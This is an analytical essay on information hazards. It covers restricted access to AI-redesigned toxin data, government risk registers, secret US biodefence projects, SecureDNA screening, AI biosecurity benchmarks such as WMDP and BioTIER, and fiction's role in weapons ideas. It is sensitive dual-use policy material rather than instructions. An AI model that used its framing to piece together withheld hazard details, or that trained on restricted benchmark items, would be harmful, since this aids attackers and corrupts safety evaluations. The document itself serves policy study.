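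IBBIS divides the restricted data into three tiers. One holds the redesigned protein sequences, another adds a record of which ones the screening software caught, and the most sensitive contains the computer code. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers apply by giving their name, affiliation and reason for wanting the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits what they can share. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down and invites them to reply if they disagree. It can release material openly once the risk has fallen, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. The Microsoft team provided an endowment to fund the arrangement indefinitely.

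The bird flu plan had failed because nobody would do this work. But IBBIS also had an easier job. Selective disclosure works best when defenders can use the remedy without seeing the restricted material, and here most of them could. A DNA company could install the updated software without seeing the redesigned toxins, whereas a laboratory looking for dangerous flu mutations needed the list of them.

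The IBBIS system is only about a year old, so it is too early to know how well it will keep the material from spreading. A signed agreement may discourage careless sharing, but it cannot recover a copied file. Withholding the material offers only modest protection, because anyone with enough skill could repeat the work with the same public tools. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says only that the material might make an attacker's work easier. The fix also may not last. James Diggans, who works for a DNA company and helped with the study, wants it repeated every six months, because the AI tools it used are already two years old.

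Others want to extend controlled access beyond a single paper. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and leaving nearly all other biological data open. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, recommends different levels of access depending on the risk of the tool and the legitimacy of the user.

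### Deciding earlier

Lewis and colleagues make three recommendations:

- anticipate possible hazards before doing the research
- consider how much the information would help both good and bad actors
- disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones

The case for anticipating hazards is strong, because a scientist or funder can still change an experiment before it begins. By the time a journal receives a manuscript, co-authors and colleagues may already have copies. Journals are also poorly prepared, since only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that answered a survey described by Holtcamp had a written policy on research that could be misused.

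Early checks need not slow much research. In an initial screening, reviewers flagged about 100 (2.9%) of 3,444 progress reports on research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Another team flagged about 12 of 734 research registrations, then decided on closer inspection that nobody could readily use any of them to harm the public.

But such checks can miss dangers that nobody has imagined. In 1943 Arthur Galston, a botany student, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers later used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. A reviewer looking for weapons research would have had no obvious reason to stop him.

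Estimating who benefits from a detail means asking what it adds to information already available. The *Science* paper did this by dividing its data into tiers, and as a result it included more than its preprint had. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a danger can do far more harm than overestimating it. They also value research that reduces the uncertainty. These two pieces of advice can conflict, as they did in the botulinum case, where caution kept other laboratories from discovering that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

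Lewis and colleagues suggest checking who receives sensitive information, as IBBIS now does. Scientists can also avoid mentioning how a result might be misused, or rely on jargon and unexplained laboratory skills to hinder misuse. These precautions take little effort, but they may protect less as scientific literature becomes easier to understand.

After a dispute over export controls in the late 1980s, many cryptographers began voluntarily sending papers to the National Security Agency before publication. The National Academies thought this worked partly because the field was small. At the time of their report, the leading cryptography journal printed about 20 papers a year, while the American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals printed 6,000. Biologists could not submit everything for review, so someone would first have to decide which papers looked dangerous.

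### What the gap gives away

A redaction can show an attacker which information is valuable. Anyone who followed the bird flu dispute learned that a particular set of mutations could make the virus spread between mammals, and that 23 experts thought the list too dangerous to print. Soviet translators had learned something similar from a cut in the Smyth Report. A paper written without the details would have attracted less attention than one from which a committee publicly removed them.

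Other people may also work out the withheld details. Fouchier and Kawaoka had reached the same general result independently, so redacting one paper would have achieved little if the other appeared in full. A third laboratory would have known before starting that the experiment could succeed. Google's quantum circuit stayed hidden for only two months under similar conditions. A biological redaction might last longer, because repeating the work requires suitable facilities and skilled staff as well as a good idea, but several laboratories already had the facilities and staff.

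Even if nobody works out the withheld details, the announcement remains an attention hazard. Fouchier told a conference about his virus before the board discussed redacting his paper. The protein-design team reduced this problem by waiting to announce the danger until the software was fixed, but when no remedy exists, there may be no obvious time to make the announcement.

Selective disclosure therefore suits data hazards much better than idea hazards. An entry in a catalogue of unbuilt technologies may consist only of an idea, with no sequence or code to remove. The compiler could leave out the explanation of why the idea might work, but defenders would then have less reason to believe it. Alexanian met scientists who had read several papers about AI and biological weapons that contained little data. She thinks this was often because the authors feared information hazards. The scientists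 found the protein-design study much more convincing because it showed them data.

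## Can a catalogue be kept where only defenders read it?

A compiler who won't publish the evidence behind an entry can still show it to people who need it. The catalogue then has two versions, a full one for chosen readers and a less detailed one for everyone else. The British and American governments already assess some risks this way, and cryptographers have designed a list that can be used to block dangerous orders without anyone reading it.

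### Britain's secret and public lists

The British government describes the most serious dangers facing the country in a classified National Security Risk Assessment. It also publishes a version for emergency planners, businesses and charities, the National Risk Register, which it based directly on the classified assessment for the first time in 2023. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026), came out on 14 July. It added seven risks, including cyber attacks on water systems, and dropped the loss of Russian gas, according to Defence Online (2026).

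In England, police, councils and other services plan for emergencies together in local resilience forums. According to *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 House of Lords committee report, the forums received paper copies of an intermediate "Official-Sensitive" version and used it to write their own plans.

This arrangement suits dangers whose effects matter more to planners than their causes. A hospital needs a generator whether a storm or a saboteur cuts off its electricity. The same approach can even cover a danger that nobody has identified. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) highlights a pandemic of "disease X", a common placeholder for an unknown illness. Hospitals can plan for disease X without a description of any microbe, but nobody can develop a vaccine for it until the microbe is identified.

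Most of these documents concern dangers that already exist. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) publishes an unclassified threat assessment each year, but it mainly covers the next twelve months. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), however, is a public list of 26 longer-term risks, including technological and biological ones.

### The people who don't get a copy

During the COVID-19 pandemic, English universities, charities and social housing providers proved essential to the response. One forum manager told the Lords committee that local forums had no firm basis for sharing information with them because the law on emergency planning did not name them. The compilers can also miss relevant information. In 2021 the government was setting up an office to look out for emerging technologies but had no plans to use the office's findings in the classified assessment.

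Secrecy may also leave legislators uninformed. In January 2026 the government released part of an intelligence assessment on how ecosystem collapse threatens national security, but only after an environmental group made a freedom of information request. In June an MP was still asking when Parliament could read the rest, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026).

Mistakes can survive for a long time when a catalogue has few readers. The official in charge of Britain's assessment told the Lords committee that other governments had considered it a "gold standard" before the pandemic. The committee also heard that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. The peer who opened a debate on the committee's report pointed out that about 211,000 people had died by January 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). Secrecy may not have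 caused the underestimate, since outside experts might have made it too. But a minister said in the same debate that outsiders had challenged the next classified version much more and had made it more robust.

Secret documents may also be easier to neglect. The government is now revising its classified crisis plans, known as the War Books, for the first time since 2004. If the plans had been public, someone would probably have complained sooner that they were out of date.

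### Defensive work that looks like a weapons programme

In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess new biological threats every two years. In *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker wrote that such work could range from writing scenarios to creating new pathogens in a laboratory. A catalogue requires only the writing, but its compilers have to judge whether each danger is feasible, and an experiment is often the most convincing way to find out.

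Other countries may find it hard to tell those experiments from work on a weapon. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects:

- Project Jefferson, a military plan to reproduce a modified Russian strain of anthrax and test the American vaccine against it
- Project Clear Vision, in which a CIA contractor rebuilt and tested a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs
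- Project Bacchus, in which a Pentagon agency built a small germ production plant from commercial parts, to see whether others could do the same

The projects had a plausible defensive purpose. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, reports that the Pentagon had not yet made the anthrax strain, the plant produced only harmless substitutes, and the bomblet had no fuse. The White House called the research purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001).

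It is less clear whether the projects were legal. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, allows countries to keep germs in types and quantities they can justify for protection or other peaceful purposes. Its ban on equipment for delivering germs as weapons has no such exception, so some lawyers thought the bomblet broke the treaty whatever its purpose. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

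The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations it sent other treaty members to build trust. Tucker thought that if Iran had done the same work in secret, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of a violation. A European official told Brugger that the revelations would make it easier for other countries to pass off questionable work as defence. The Acronym Institute's list of press reports (2001) includes an Associated Press story headed "US anthrax plan worries Russians".

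How much harm this did is uncertain. Governments said little in public, and the attacks of 11 September came a week later. Neither Brugger nor Tucker names a country that started a weapons programme because of the projects. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* still concludes that such work makes biological attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately causing disease. That is possible but would be very hard to measure. The Soviet belief that America had never given up germ weapons is a better reason for concern, because it shows that a rival can hold such a suspicion for years.

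Secrecy also weakened oversight at home. Tucker writes that in the late 1990s the Pentagon and intelligence agencies went beyond their 1975 guidelines without telling Congress, and that even the White House's National Security Council staff did not know about all the work. A Pentagon spokeswoman said in 2001 that officials had given "the appropriate congressional briefings". Both accounts could be true if the briefings came late or reached few members. Each agency judged for itself whether its research complied with the treaty. The advisory board that later reviewed the bird flu papers had no authority over government research that was classified from the start.

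Tucker wanted the US government to declare every project to other countries, including classified ones, while withholding dangerous details. He also wanted allies to take part in the research and other agencies to review it. These steps would reduce suspicion, though rivals would still have to trust the United States about the details it withheld. Outside reviewers might also correct what Tucker calls mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume that an enemy would solve a problem the way they would. That mistake is especially likely in a secret catalogue if its authors and readers all have similar training.

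### A list that nobody can read

DNA companies check orders against a list of hazards, but publishing the whole list would help people avoid detection. Customers also want to keep their orders private, because a DNA sequence can be a trade secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, which compares orders with the list while keeping both secret. Its designers include Esvelt, the biologist who refused to cite public hazards, and Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, two of the inventors of RSA encryption.

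The company's computer first cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long. The people who build the list cut up the hazardous sequences in the same way. If a piece of the order matches one on the list, the order may be dangerous.

The system compares the pieces without revealing them by turning each one into a hash, the kind of one-way string that Anthropic published in place of some of its flaw reports. An ordinary hash is too weak, because somebody who obtained the hashed list could hash pieces of every known virus and see which ones matched. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret number, called a key, into every hash. A separate computer, the keyserver, holds the key and applies it without seeing the DNA.

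Multiplication gives a simplified picture of how this works. Suppose the number 5 represents a piece of DNA and the key is 7. The company picks a random number, 3, and sends the keyserver 5 × 3 = 15. The keyserver multiplies 15 by 7 and returns 105. The company divides by 3 and gets 35, which is 5 × 7, without sending the 5 to the keyserver. In this version the company could discover the key by dividing 35 by 5, so the real system uses an operation that an ordinary computer cannot practically undo.

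The company then sends 35 to a third computer, the database, which holds hazards that have been through the same process. If 35 is among them, the company should refuse the order. Whoever runs the database can't tell what the customer ordered or what the hazards are.

Anyone who stole the key could test guesses about the list as fast as they liked, so the designers split it into shares held by several keyservers. With five keyservers, for example, any three could do the calculation together without assembling the whole key. The system replaces the shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three keyservers before the next change. The keyservers also limit how many pieces a company can check.

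In a trial on 67 million letters of DNA from real customer orders, the system would have refused about 0.4% of genes. Every refused gene came from a close relative of a listed hazard, so the researchers counted no random false alarms.

Baum and colleagues write that, "by design, no one" knows the full list of hazards in the database. A scientist who discovered a new threat could add it without telling the people who run the system or even the other contributors. This secrecy would be valuable if the threat were too sensitive to describe. But in 2024 every hazard in the database was already public, so the trial did not test hidden entries.

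Hidden entries would be hard to correct. When an order matches a public hazard, the system shows which one, and the customer can object. A customer refused because of a hidden entry couldn't tell whether the refusal was a mistake. The refusal would also reveal that something in the order was on the list, so a patient attacker might learn about the list by submitting many orders and seeing which were refused. Limiting the number of checks would slow this down but not prevent it.

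An independent review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), found weaknesses that could prevent the system from detecting tampering with the database's responses. Any screening also fails if a buyer can get DNA without going through it.

SecureDNA shows that defenders can use a list they cannot read if they only need a yes or no answer. But most readers of a catalogue need an explanation, because they have to decide which vaccine to fund or which experiment to stop.

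### Exam questions about dangerous knowledge

AI developers want to know whether their models have learned anything dangerous, but a good set of test questions is a small catalogue of dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to avoid writing such a catalogue. They worked out how an attacker might proceed, then wrote multiple-choice questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous part, is close to it or is a component of it. Similarly, an examiner could ask how the pins and springs in a lock work without asking how to pick it.

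Li and colleagues found that models with lower scores were also less able to help with malicious tasks, which suggests that the substitute questions measure something useful. The substitutes are imperfect, since a model might fail a question about pins and springs and still have memorised one way of picking a lock. A careful reader might also guess from the choice of questions what the researchers feared.

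*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains more direct questions about dangerous knowledge and restricts who can see them. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, and each needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. The researchers sorted the prompts by who should get an answer. In the table, "dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes.

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
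|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Nobody except specially vetted researchers testing the safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

The bottom tier stops a developer from getting a perfect score with a model that refuses to discuss biology at all. Some of its prompts mark the safe side of the boundary by asking for harmless or widely known facts about alarming subjects.

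AI developers and established safety researchers must request the full set of prompts from Marshall and colleagues. Their public paper uses a code name for one subject that most of the 52 models they tested discussed freely. Naming it would have shown attackers what to ask about, and developers who could fix the gap can request the details privately. The researchers also withheld some prompts from everyone. If a model does much better on the circulated prompts than on the withheld ones, its developer has probably trained it on the test, which gives some warning that the set has spread.

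Leaking these prompts would do less harm than leaking a full catalogue because the prompts contain questions but not answers. User tiers are harder to enforce. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that people can share or fake credentials, and that confirming who someone is does not reveal what they intend to do.

### How long can 200 people keep a secret?

Suppose that 200 people can read a restricted catalogue, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

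With 20 readers, the risk falls to about 18%. Keeping all 200 but making each ten times as reliable would have the same effect. The 0.1% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure, but a large group can be a serious risk even when each member is very trustworthy. Tucker reports that by June 2004 more than 11,000 people had permission to work with America's select agents. At a rate of 0.1%, about eleven of them would misuse that access each year. Tucker thought trusted insiders were a greater danger than burglars, and the FBI's later conclusion that an army scientist had sent the anthrax letters supports him.

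One remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing sensitive information so that each person sees only the part their work needs. Suppose the catalogue has 100 entries, and its keepers divide them into ten parts with 20 readers each. The chance of at least one leak in ten years is still 86%, because there are still 200 readers, but each leak exposes ten entries instead of 100. The average share of the catalogue that leaks in that time falls from 86% to 18%.

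Dividing the catalogue into compartments also stops readers from comparing entries across them. A hundred entries make 4,950 possible pairs, but ten readers with ten different entries each can compare only 450 of them, or about 9%. Defenders might miss that two weapons in different compartments depend on the same scarce material, or that one drug would protect against both. The compilation effect can help defenders as well as attackers. The case against mirror bacteria came from immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists discussing the subject together, which strict compartments would have prevented.

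The US government had a similar problem on a larger scale. Its bioterrorism assessment did not show how serious the threat of germ attacks was compared with other kinds of terrorism or ordinary epidemics, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). In 2007 President Bush ordered an assessment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

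A few coordinators could read the whole catalogue and look for connections. Five coordinators as reliable as the other readers would add about a 5% chance that all of it leaks within ten years. That risk may be acceptable, but five people are unlikely to understand every field on the list.

The calculation is too optimistic if readers share a computer system, because one stolen password could expose every compartment. A private compiler also has little legal protection. Nuclear weapons data may be secret by law from the moment it is created, but for most other subjects the compiler can only ask readers to sign an agreement and hope they keep to it.

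Undetected leaks may be the worst, because attackers then have the catalogue while many defenders still don't. Suppose a private warning gives defenders an 80% chance of learning about a danger in time, and preparing would prevent half of the harm. If attackers are certain to get the leaked catalogue, the expected harm is 60 out of 100, compared with 50 if the compiler had published it. Keepers who discover a leak can reduce that harm by warning everyone else quickly, so they should write the public version in advance.

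## Do science fiction and futurism already serve as catalogues?

Novelists and film-makers have described unbuilt weapons for more than a century. The plotters in an 1895 novel by Robert Cromie planned to "undo creation" with an atomic device, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction. If attackers can find such ideas in a bookshop, they may not learn much from a committee's list. How much they would learn depends on what people have taken from fiction, which could be an idea for a weapon, a reason to want one, a technical detail or a warning.

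### What Szilard took from Wells

In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. Szilard read it in Berlin in 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but he did not recall it as the source of the idea. In interviews taped around 1960, he said that the book impressed him greatly, "but I didn't regard it as anything but fiction" (Szilard, 1968, *Reminiscences*). He was not working in nuclear physics when he read it.

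The idea came to Szilard in September 1933, after he read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed talk of large-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". He was still thinking about this as he crossed a London street and realized that if an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Wells's bombs worked differently. They contained an invented element, Carolinium, and went on exploding after they landed.

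In the best-known case of a novel influencing a weapon, the novel made the inventor more cautious. When Szilard applied for his chain reaction patent in 1934, he wanted to keep it secret because he knew what it would mean, "and I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells". The British Admiralty kept the patent sealed until September 1949, a month after the first Soviet atomic test.

This account relies on Szilard's memory of events almost thirty years earlier. *England 1933* (1967), a draft of his memoirs, is much the same, but it isn't independent evidence because he wrote it too. A letter he wrote in March 1934 is better evidence. He sent a British industrialist some pages of the novel and suggested that writers might be better forecasters than scientists.

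Other people could read Wells, but few seem to have drawn Szilard's conclusion. Szilard failed to interest the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, both future Nobel laureates. Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia.

### The Cartmill affair

In 1943 Cleve Cartmill, a minor writer, proposed a story about a "super-bomb" to John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Campbell replied with technical explanations. He told Cartmill it was "fact, not theory" that researchers had separated pounds of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. The United States had far less than that at the time. Cartmill copied Campbell's explanations almost word for word into "Deadline", which appeared in the March 1944 issue. In the story, an agent of the "Seilla" has to destroy an atomic bomb belonging to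 the "Sixa".

On 8 March a counter-intelligence agent arrived unannounced at Campbell's office. *The Astounding Investigation* (Berger, 1984) reports from the investigation file that Campbell accepted complete responsibility for the story. He also gave the agent a long lecture on the public history of atomic energy. In California, investigators recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and had his postman question him. Cartmill first claimed to have relied on general knowledge, then admitted that most of the material came from Campbell's letters.

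The investigators found no leak. Bunk points out that when one of Cartmill's characters asks whether another has heard of U-235, the answer is "Who hasn't?" The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, says that Cartmill was right about uranium-235 but about little else. Benford (1995), in *Old Legends*, says that Cartmill's bomb would not have worked.

But W. B. Parsons, a security officer at the Oak Ridge uranium plant, was still worried, because the story brought public facts together in one convenient place. The government kept this concern private in 1944, so it did not confirm to the story's readers that the subject was important. It made the same argument about compiling public facts when it sued *The Progressive* 35 years later.

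The government could have ruined *Astounding* by banning it from the mail, but it sent Campbell a stern letter instead. Campbell's explanation, given to The New Yorker in August 1945, was that he had persuaded the Army that it would look suspicious if the magazine stopped mentioning atomic bombs. The interview is quoted in a forum discussion, *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, and a fan magazine, Scientifictionist (1946), was repeating his explanation by April 1946. His argument was sensible, since a gap in the physics journals had already caught Flerov's attention.

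However, we have mainly Campbell's own word that it persuaded the Army. The New York Review of Science Fiction found no record of his reply to the letter and reports that atomic war stories disappeared from *Astounding* for about a year. The Army may therefore have got the silence it wanted on that subject while letting the magazine continue. Its investigators had also found no spy, which was a simpler reason for leniency.

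According to another story, Campbell discovered the secret laboratory at Los Alamos because so many of his subscribers had moved there. *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers* calls this a likely urban legend, since nobody at the laboratory had a Los Alamos mailing address.

Other wartime fiction would also have been hard for a spy to use. Albert Leffingwell's 1944 thriller *The Last Secret* took its account of a uranium bomb almost verbatim from a newspaper report, in which a science writer complained that the government was suppressing the subject. Leffingwell also knew that hundreds of physicists were doing secret work. But the Nazi weapon in his plot turned out to be a ray that scoured the earth, and readers had no way to tell from the book that only the uranium was real.

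In April 1945 a newspaper strip showed Superman surviving a blast from a cyclotron, one of the subjects censors had asked editors to avoid. Lieutenant Colonel John Lansdale, a security officer, saw the strip as useful, writing that a "funny page" treatment would make many people take the machine less seriously.

### From a physicist to the cinema

Ideas also travel from scientists into fiction. In February 1950, less than a month after President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, Szilard warned in a radio discussion with other physicists that someone could design hydrogen bombs to spread long-lasting radioactivity, and that enough of them could kill everyone on Earth. The idea became known as the cobalt bomb, after the metal that would become radioactive.

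Leo Szilard, who had tried to keep fission research from Germany, publicised the idea of a cobalt bomb before anyone had built one because he wanted American voters to see where the arms race was heading. Only a government with hydrogen bombs could act on the idea, and its weapons scientists could probably have thought of it themselves.

No government is known to have built a cobalt bomb for use. Novelists and film-makers took up the idea, notably Nevil Shute in *On the Beach* (1957) and Stanley Kubrick in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). As a physicist who understood neutrons, Szilard hardly needed earlier writers to give him the idea in 1950. He apparently knew of Campbell's 1941 magazine article about radioactive "death dust", since he kept a copy, according to a comment on Wellerstein's article.

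### What Aum Shinrikyo was reading

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, is the strongest case of fiction appealing to people who went on to kill. According to the journalists David Kaplan and Andrew Marshall, the cult's chief scientist, Hideo Murai, said it was using Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories as a blueprint. In those stories, a small group of scientists preserves civilisation through a dark age, for a time by presenting its technology as a religion.

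If the report is accurate, the cult got a flattering picture of itself from Asimov, and perhaps a motive. Sarin did not come from his fiction, since German chemists had discovered it in the 1930s. The *Foundation* stories are set thousands of years in the future and contain no plan anyone could follow. The cult's belief in a coming apocalypse also had other sources, including its leader's own prophecies.

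Aum also borrowed from fringe science. Its members visited the Nikola Tesla museum in Belgrade to look for material on a supposed earthquake machine. This probably did the cult more harm than good, because it took time away from work on real weapons. The Pentagon made a similar mistake with hafnium, despite having far better scientific advice.

### Films and novels that reached presidents

The best-documented defensive effect came from *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager connects to a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how President Reagan watched it that June and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could happen. A week later Vessey told him the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on government computer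 security.

Specialists already knew about the risk shown in *WarGames* (1983). Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist whom the screenwriters consulted, had warned about networked computers in 1967. His warning had been available for 16 years, but Reagan paid attention after he saw it dramatised. Hackers also took the name "wardialing" from the film, for the practice of automatically dialling number after number in search of computers.

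*The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's 1997 novel about a bioterrorist in New York, is a weaker example. President Clinton read it and asked officials how realistic it was, and in 1998 his administration sought more money for biological defence. But the Tokyo subway attack, revelations about Iraq's weapons and a worrying government exercise had already given the administration reasons to do so. The book may have added to Clinton's urgency, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the other events. The policy was also part of a wave of public alarm, which Zawahiri may have had in mind when, in 1999, he explained al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons.

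The French defence ministry's Red Team, which began work in 2020, brought together science fiction writers and artists to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. Scientists and military officers advised them. The ministry published some of the scenarios, including one about a nation of pirates, and kept others secret.

This was close to a catalogue with a public version and a restricted one. The writers could imagine an enemy's equipment and also its aims and habits, which a table of technologies usually leaves out. Outsiders cannot tell whether the secret scenarios were useful, or dangerous enough to need hiding. Choosing which scenarios to keep secret required a judgement that publishing ordinary science fiction does not, since a publisher has no reason to hold back a story because its weapon might work.

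### Grey goo

A vivid danger can also distort the discussion of a whole field. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such machines escaped control, they might consume the living world, a danger he called "grey goo". Grey goo took up little space in a book that was mostly hopeful about the technology, but it was the part many people remembered.

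In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy cited the danger of grey goo in a widely read essay arguing that researchers should give up some lines of work. Three years later British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later said he had never used the phrase. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought Drexler's machines were impossible and accused him of frightening children.

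Meanwhile, companies were already selling products containing nanoparticles whose health effects nobody understood well. When the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology in 2004, they treated self-copying machines as a distant concern and called for research on the particles.

Drexler played the danger down in the same year. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that factories could make things atom by atom without machines that roam freely and copy themselves, so nobody would need to build such machines. Someone might still build them deliberately, but an accident was unlikely. He also told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", but the phrase remained memorable even after he corrected his argument.

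This is the information-burying hazard that Bostrom described, except that the irrelevant material was more interesting than the relevant material. People compiling an official list would face the same temptation, because the entry that makes the best headline may have little to do with the most likely harm.

### Does fiction make a ranked list redundant?

Fiction weakens one objection to a catalogue, which is that it would spread dangerous ideas. If millions of people have seen a film about an engineered plague, a government reveals very little by saying that engineered plagues are possible. A compiler could reasonably treat a familiar plot as evidence that the general idea is no longer much of a hazard.

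Science fiction writers choose weapons that make good stories, and they don't have to say which ones would work. They may not take the dangers seriously either. The science fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon recalled that writers before Hiroshima were afraid of atomic energy only "in a delicious drawing room sort of way". Berger (1976), in *The Triumph of Prophecy*, finds support for this in the stories, which were often set in the distant future or on another planet. According to Berger, of the many stories about nuclear energy with fairly contemporary settings, only Robert Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory" (1941) dealt with nuclear weapons.

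Fiction can contain a fact relevant to a dangerous technology for decades without anyone finding it useful. In 1946 Arthur C. Clarke published a story about an engineer whose body is accidentally turned into its mirror image, so that ordinary food no longer nourishes him. The story included some of the chemistry behind the later warning about mirror bacteria, but the danger it described was starvation rather than infection. It took specialists in several fields to work out why mirror-image life might threaten other people.

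The defensive cases show the same limitation. Reagan had to ask Vessey whether the film was realistic, and Clinton had to ask his own officials about the novel. Both presidents wanted a judgement of feasibility, which a good catalogue would provide but fiction could not. An attacker who reads thrillers has the same question but usually lacks access to experts who could answer it.

A ranked list therefore gives both sides information that fiction does not, much of it by leaving out implausible weapons. A spy who read *The Last Secret* in 1944 had to choose between uranium and the ray. An official list of the two with the ray crossed off would have been far more useful to him than the novel.

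## What changes when AI models can assemble hazards from public fragments?

A reader of *The Last Secret* could now ask a language model which of the weapons described was real, and probably get a sensible answer in seconds. A model can also collect facts from many public sources, so a compiler who leaves details out of an entry has to consider whether a reader could use a model to recover them.

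### When does a collection become a secret?

The compilation effect, in which harmless facts become sensitive together, can reveal quantities as well as ideas. A shipping record from a weapons plant may show only a small delivery, but enough of these records would show how much the plant makes. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, quotes a 1959 bulletin in which the US Atomic Energy Commission warned its staff about this.

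Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, thought officials often made a mistake by classifying collections of unclassified items. If a clerk could assemble a collection, so could an enemy, and classifying it would achieve little. If the collection gave away a secret, officials should have held back at least one of the items. He compared a secret to a photograph cut into pieces, some of which have to stay hidden.

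Quist treats an expert's collection differently, because an expert who picks out the reliable facts or comments on their accuracy adds information that may itself deserve protection. He also cites government guidance that lets officials classify the fact that a list is complete or that it represents an official evaluation. A government's ranked catalogue of dangers would be an official evaluation, whether or not it was complete.

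The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they revealed a sensitive relationship that the separate items did not. But the order applied only to information the government owned, controlled or had produced, so it would not cover most private catalogues.

Quist's distinction depends on expertise being scarce, since a clerk can gather facts but only an expert can tell which ones matter. If a model can do some of the expert's work cheaply, an enemy has less need for the expert's list. Holding back a key piece also gives less protection if a model can infer it.

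### What young physicists managed without AI

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing whether a small country could design an atomic bomb from public sources. The test, called the Nth Country Experiment after whichever country might get the bomb next, is a useful baseline for judging what AI adds.

The laboratory picked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that published newly declassified papers on the experiment, the three men had to avoid classified information but could use the laboratory's computers. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer with "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". They needed security clearances because anything they worked out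 would immediately be secret.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took about three person-years, and Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966. Dobson later recalled James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, telling them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. Quist mentions a guideline from America's wartime bomb project under which 15 person-years was a substantial effort, five times what the Livermore design took.

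When asked, Frank suggested that not just any three physicists would have succeeded, because the three in the experiment were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had the advantage of knowing from the start that a bomb was possible. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Groves telling Congress in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off".

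Designing the weapon was also cheap compared with making the plutonium for it. The experiment's report put the cost of a reactor and processing plants to make 50 kilograms of plutonium at about $60 million. Running them would cost another $10 million a year and require several hundred employees.

In 2025 the Energy Department was still withholding the experiment's bibliography, even though anyone could read the publications it lists. A reader of the list would learn which of the many available papers had been worth reading. Quist thought this sort of expert selection could deserve protection.

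A model would improve on this baseline only if it let less talented people do similar work, or let talented people do it much faster.

### Finding, joining, inferring and proposing

People who say that a model could assemble a weapon may have any of four abilities in mind:

- retrieving a fact that someone has published
- joining published facts that nobody has connected
- inferring a fact that someone has left out
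- proposing something new, such as a design that nobody has published

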